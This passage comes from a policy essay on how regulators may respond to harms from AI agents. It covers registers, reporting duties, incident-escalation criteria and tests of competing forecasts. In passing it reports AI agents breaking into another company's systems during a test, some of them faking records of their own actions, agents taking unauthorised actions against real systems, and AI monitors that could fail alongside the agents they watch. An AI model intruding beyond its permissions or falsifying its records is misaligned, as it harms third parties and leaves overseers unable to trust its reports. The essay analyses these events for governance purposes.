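| Traceable cause | Usually, if someone kept records | Seldom for any one victim | Only by combining several firms' records |
| Identifiable victims | Yes, often companies | Many, mostly scattered | Yes, all at once |
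| Standing regulator | In finance, but hardly for tests inside American AI companies | Several, none responsible for the total | Separate ones for each sector |
| Ready remedy | Isolation, monitoring, limits on access | Partial for fraud, disputed for jobs | Trading halts in share markets, little elsewhere |
| Industry's stance | Accepts mild rules | Likely to oppose costly limits | Not yet known |
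| Rivalry between states | Matters little for domestic rules | Matters if limits slow the economy | Matters for limits, less for warnings |
| Speed | Hours or days | Years | Minutes |
| Reversibility | Good, except for stolen data or models | Money can come back, careers less easily | Depends on stopping it early |
| Predicted pattern | Early rules where a regulator exists | Late rules, after measurement | Quick halts in finance, elsewhere a law only after a catastrophe |

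### Intrusions and financial losses

A traceable break-in or trading loss is the harm most likely to lead to early rules, which will probably come first from financial supervisors. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that write AI rules but host no developer of the most advanced models, from the European Union and Britain to Kenya and Peru. It identifies five sets of AI guidance for financial firms. None is a statute, but the paper rates 15 of the 21 provisions as enforceable in practice, because a supervisor can raise the matter the next time it inspects the bank. A ministry that publishes advice for the general public has no similar way to enforce it.

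The July attack happened during a test inside an AI company, where the United States has no comparable supervisor, so victims and campaigners have to use the courts. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's law on access to computers (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The group asked for an order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's systems without permission, but not for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". If the group wins, a judge could impose a binding duty on OpenAI before Congress passes binding rules for the industry.

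State legislatures may also act before Congress, according to Lau and colleagues. In November the Democrats increased their governorships to 30 and took full control of six more states.

This prediction depends on investigators being able to find out whose agent did the damage. OpenAI could trace its own agents because it had records of the test. But Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that someone harmed by an agent that has worked alone for days may have no way to find the person behind it. The victim can't sue without identifying a defendant. She proposes that the law require agents to be listed in a public register that links each one to a responsible person or company. Businesses would have to check an agent's registration before dealing with it, so the government could shut a dangerous agent out of the market by cancelling its registration.

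A register would work well for agents that buy supplies or sign contracts. It would help less with break-ins, because an agent can enter a system through a security flaw without showing its registration. For those cases, investigators would still need records from the developer or whoever hosted the agent.

### Fraud and displaced work

When harm is spread thinly over many people, regulation will probably come more slowly, as it did for asbestos and leaded petrol. Suppose agents steal $40 from each of 50 million people. The total of $2 billion is twice the property damage that California's SB 53 treats as catastrophic. But the law counts only damage from a single incident, and hundreds of separate groups might have run the agents. Few victims would sue over $40, and many would never learn that an agent was involved.

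Deepfakes, which use AI to fake a person's image or voice, are the nearest existing case. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies methods that epidemiologists use for outbreaks. It divides the course of an AI harm into six phases, from no known cases through rapid growth to a steady level that may or may not be under control. The paper covers 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. After adjustment for media attention and the spread of the tools, the risk jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months.

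The jump still appeared when the researchers changed their method in several ways, but their label for the years after it is less certain. They had no count of the tools' users, so they relied on the number of programmers who had bookmarked the software. Their full set of rules also classed the later period as under control, but they called it uncontrolled in the main text because they knew of no outside measure that had reduced the risk in all cases.

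According to the same study, regulators found self-driving cars easier to deal with than deepfakes because a few companies ran identifiable fleets under government permits, so officials knew whom to call. After one of Uber's cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company suspended all its self-driving operations and several states investigated. People had copied the deepfake tools thousands of times before any regulator took an interest, and nobody could withdraw them. The adjusted risk dropped clearly after the video platform TikTok adopted a policy in August 2020, but the study found no such benefit from the international declarations and broad laws of 2022 to 2024.

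Agents could resemble either case. An agent that runs on its developer's servers is like a car in a fleet, because the developer can change it or switch it off. An agent built on a model that anyone can download is more like the deepfake tools. Rules on fraud will therefore probably come sooner where criminals have to go through a bank or a platform. This is especially likely if the law makes banks refund defrauded customers, because banks then have their own reason to want a remedy.

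Harm to children may be even harder to prove, although the public tolerates it least. At a conference panel in June 2026, Andrew Strait of Britain's AI Security Institute said that regulators had needed whistleblowers and internal company studies before they could act on social media. Bracy (2026) reports in *AI risks are here* that evidence is even harder to collect for chatbots, because the conversations are private.

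The response to job losses is the hardest part to predict. Job losses could anger voters without any accident, and a factory or office closing on a known date would give them a specific event to blame. Many voters already supported local limits on data centres. But no regulator has the power to stop employers from automating jobs, and employers who save money by doing so would resist a limit. Governments' first response is more likely to be quick spending on retraining or benefits, much as Congress paid for relief during Covid-19, than regulation of how agents are used.

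### Cascades

In a cascade, each agent might do roughly what its owner intended. One firm's agents could see prices fall and sell, other firms' agents could sell in response, and a payment system might stop before any person understood the cause. OpenAI's 1,200 agents showed that agents can coordinate on a large scale, but one company owned them all and could read their messages afterwards. If several companies owned the agents, nobody would have the whole record.

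On the same panel as Strait, Gill Whitehead of Oxford University said that Silicon Valley Bank collapsed within 48 hours without AI being involved, and warned that people might lose confidence in a bank as automated systems take over more of finance. Another speaker, Simon MacDougall, said that the biggest shock does not always bring new rules, because timing, public pressure and the way shocks combine also matter.

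In share trading, a small cascade would probably lead to new trading pauses within weeks, as the flash crash did. Elsewhere it would more likely lead only to an inquiry, as the near-failure of Long-Term Capital Management did. The catastrophe view therefore gives the best prediction for cascades outside finance. On that view, there would be little binding regulation until a large cascade occurred, and lawmakers would then pass a law based on whatever drafts existed.

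Even if the AI Kill Switch Act passed, an official might need hours to work out which agents to shut down, while the worst of the flash crash was over in minutes. Switching off a widely used model could also interrupt services that had nothing to do with the cascade. The stock exchanges' automatic pauses avoid the delay because nobody has to decide in the middle of a panic.

Human supervision may not catch a cascade either. According to Krishnan, METR president Chris Painter told the September Senate hearing that agents often do too much, too fast, for people to supervise in detail, so companies use other AI systems to watch them. If the agents and the systems watching them have the same weakness, they could fail together.

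### Why reporting rules matter

Regulators can respond to a contained loss only if they hear about it. In the opinion article *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, Branch (2026) objects that developers largely decide for themselves how to disclose incidents. A company that reports every failure looks more dangerous than a competitor that keeps quiet.

With thin harm, one report says very little, and officials need a count they can trust and some measure of how much people use the technology. Abraham and colleagues showed this with self-driving cars. California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days, so the researchers could compare those reports with incidents that had reached a public database through the press. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12. When the researchers used each source to decide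 which phase the risk was in, the answers agreed in 15.3 per cent of months, and chance alone would have given 9.7 per cent. (The paper counts 85 months in the comparison, although the dates it gives cover 74.)

Counts of press-reported incidents can also mislead people about the trend. The number of incidents in the database stayed about level while the cars drove many more miles, so the rate per mile may have fallen, though the drop was small enough to be due to chance. No agency publishes a measure of AI agent use comparable to miles driven, so if reported incidents double, nobody outside the companies can tell whether agents have become more dangerous or only more widely used.

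#### Triggers that wait for harm

A duty to report also needs a rule about which events count. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident should go to international authorities and tests them on ten real or alleged incidents. Five qualified for the highest level, two for a lower alert and three for neither. The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear AI cause, such as a state-backed hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. They worked less well on near misses and on harm that builds up from many small cases.

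The researchers then found four faults in existing rules, chiefly the EU's AI Act and SB 53:

- **Most triggers require harm first.** Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, counts only if it leads to death, injury or damage to property. The developer would see the theft but might never see the damage.
- **The rules assess incidents one at a time.** At its peak, the chatbot Grok made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. Any one of them might have scored as a moderate harm.
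- **Some thresholds are hard to apply.** A developer cannot easily measure "serious harm to a person's health", while SB 53's figures of 50 casualties or $1 billion miss a breach that seriously harms 10,000 people in lesser ways.
- **The rules expect an event with a beginning and an end.** OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 people a week who used ChatGPT showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, but no single date marks the start of that harm.

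One clause of SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody has been harmed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face faked some records of their own actions, so that clause might have applied to them.

For harm without a clear beginning, Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which track fraud against a normal level and act when losses rise above an agreed limit. This would suit small frauds by AI agents. But whoever sets the normal level decides how much harm to accept, and developers alone hold most of the data. Robert Kehoe made this kind of mistake with lead when he assumed that the amount in Mexican farmers' bodies was natural.

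#### Duties borrowed from other fields

Schwab and colleagues looked for reporting duties in all twenty jurisdictions, using the rules as they stood on 30 July 2026. They found 27 provisions that required or recommended a report, and confirmed 78 places where such a provision was missing. They argue that a duty is enforceable only if it specifies who receives the report, what triggers it, how soon it is due and what happens to someone who fails to send it. Only three of the 27 provisions set both a deadline and a penalty or other consequence. Outside the EU, no developer had a binding duty to report a serious AI incident.

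Many governments instead rely on a reporting duty written for something else. Schwab and colleagues found eight such duties in rules on financial crime, cyberattacks, data protection and online safety. Borrowing a duty saves time because the regulator already knows the firms and has powers over them. But the duty still covers only the kinds of events it was written for. An AI incident that exposes no personal data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious payment may not have to be reported to anyone, however serious it is. If an agent gave the police a false tip about a murder, probably none of these rules would require a report.

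Regulators can adapt an existing reporting duty to cover AI without creating a new institution, as Israel and India have done. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells banks and other firms to report suspicions that arise from the use of generative AI or deepfakes, so that officials can find those cases later. India's cybersecurity agency added AI-assisted attacks to the events that organisations must report within six hours.

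Near misses are a larger gap, because no jurisdiction in the study had a binding duty to report them. The EU's voluntary code lets the developer judge whether a near miss undermines its case that the model is safe. Under South Korea's voluntary guidance, financial firms should report as soon as they think a serious incident may occur, but there is no penalty if they don't. Yet near misses happen often enough to be worth collecting. Britain's AI Security Institute reported nineteen cases, across ten test runs, in which agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people.

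No body in any of the twenty jurisdictions had the job of combining reports from different developers. If agents from five companies failed in the same way, each report might look minor on its own. The same gap would also hide the early signs of a cascade.

These findings are about the text of rules, and a regulator may do more or less than its rules require. The study of jurisdictions leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. The test of escalation criteria used only ten incidents, which the researchers chose and judged themselves. All three papers came from one research programme, Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, and two share authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be. The comparison with California's collision reports is the strongest evidence of the three, because the researchers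 could check their method against an outside record.

### Tests that would separate the views

Two months after Hugging Face's disclosure was too soon to judge Congress. By 16 September 2026, its chance to act before the midterm elections had essentially gone, according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). A fairer date is 16 July 2028, two years after the disclosure. The main test is whether Congress passes a binding statute on advanced AI or agents by then without a catastrophe happening first.

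The terms need to be defined now, before anyone knows the result. A statute counts as binding only if it gives developers or operators duties that a court or agency can enforce, so money for a testing centre or new limits on chip exports would not count. A catastrophe can be defined using SB 53's thresholds for casualties and damage from a single incident.

| Result by 16 July 2028, with no catastrophe | What it would support |
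|---|---|
| A federal statute whose main duties were in drafts from before 16 July 2026 | Events release laws already prepared |
| A federal statute whose main duties appear in no earlier draft | Contained losses can move even a legislature, and can shape what it passes |
| Binding rules on agents in banking or share trading, but none on tests inside AI companies | Contained losses are enough where a regulator exists |
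| Strict limits on agents' fraud before anyone has measured it well | Evidence against the view that diffuse harm waits for proof |
| Compulsory automatic halts outside finance before any cascade | Institutions can act before harm |
| No new binding rule on agents anywhere in the United States | Only a catastrophe moves institutions, but weakly |

The last result would be weak evidence because other things could explain it. Trump opposes rules that slow the industry, and his term runs past the date. Crowell & Moring also expect divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Suppose someone thinks a statute has a 5 per cent chance of passing by then if a catastrophe is necessary, and a 40 per cent chance if it is not. The first figure is above zero because the definitions might miss something. A statute would then multiply the odds against the catastrophe view by eight,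 while the absence of one would multiply the odds in its favour by only about 1.6 (0.95/0.60).

Europe is a clearer test of the contained-loss view because the European Commission already has power over AI developers and doesn't need a new statute. A fine or an order to make changes because of the 2026 incidents would support the view. If companies answered the Commission's questions poorly and it did nothing beyond sending letters, the view would have failed in the place that best meets its conditions.

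The next break-in will test the claim that people get used to each step. *Will there be warning shots?* predicts that slightly more capable AI escape attempts will no longer be news. If another break-in as serious as the one at Hugging Face leads to fewer hearings and less new legislation, that would support the prediction. A larger response would suggest that incidents have a cumulative effect on legislators, and that a series of contained losses might lead to regulation without a catastrophe.
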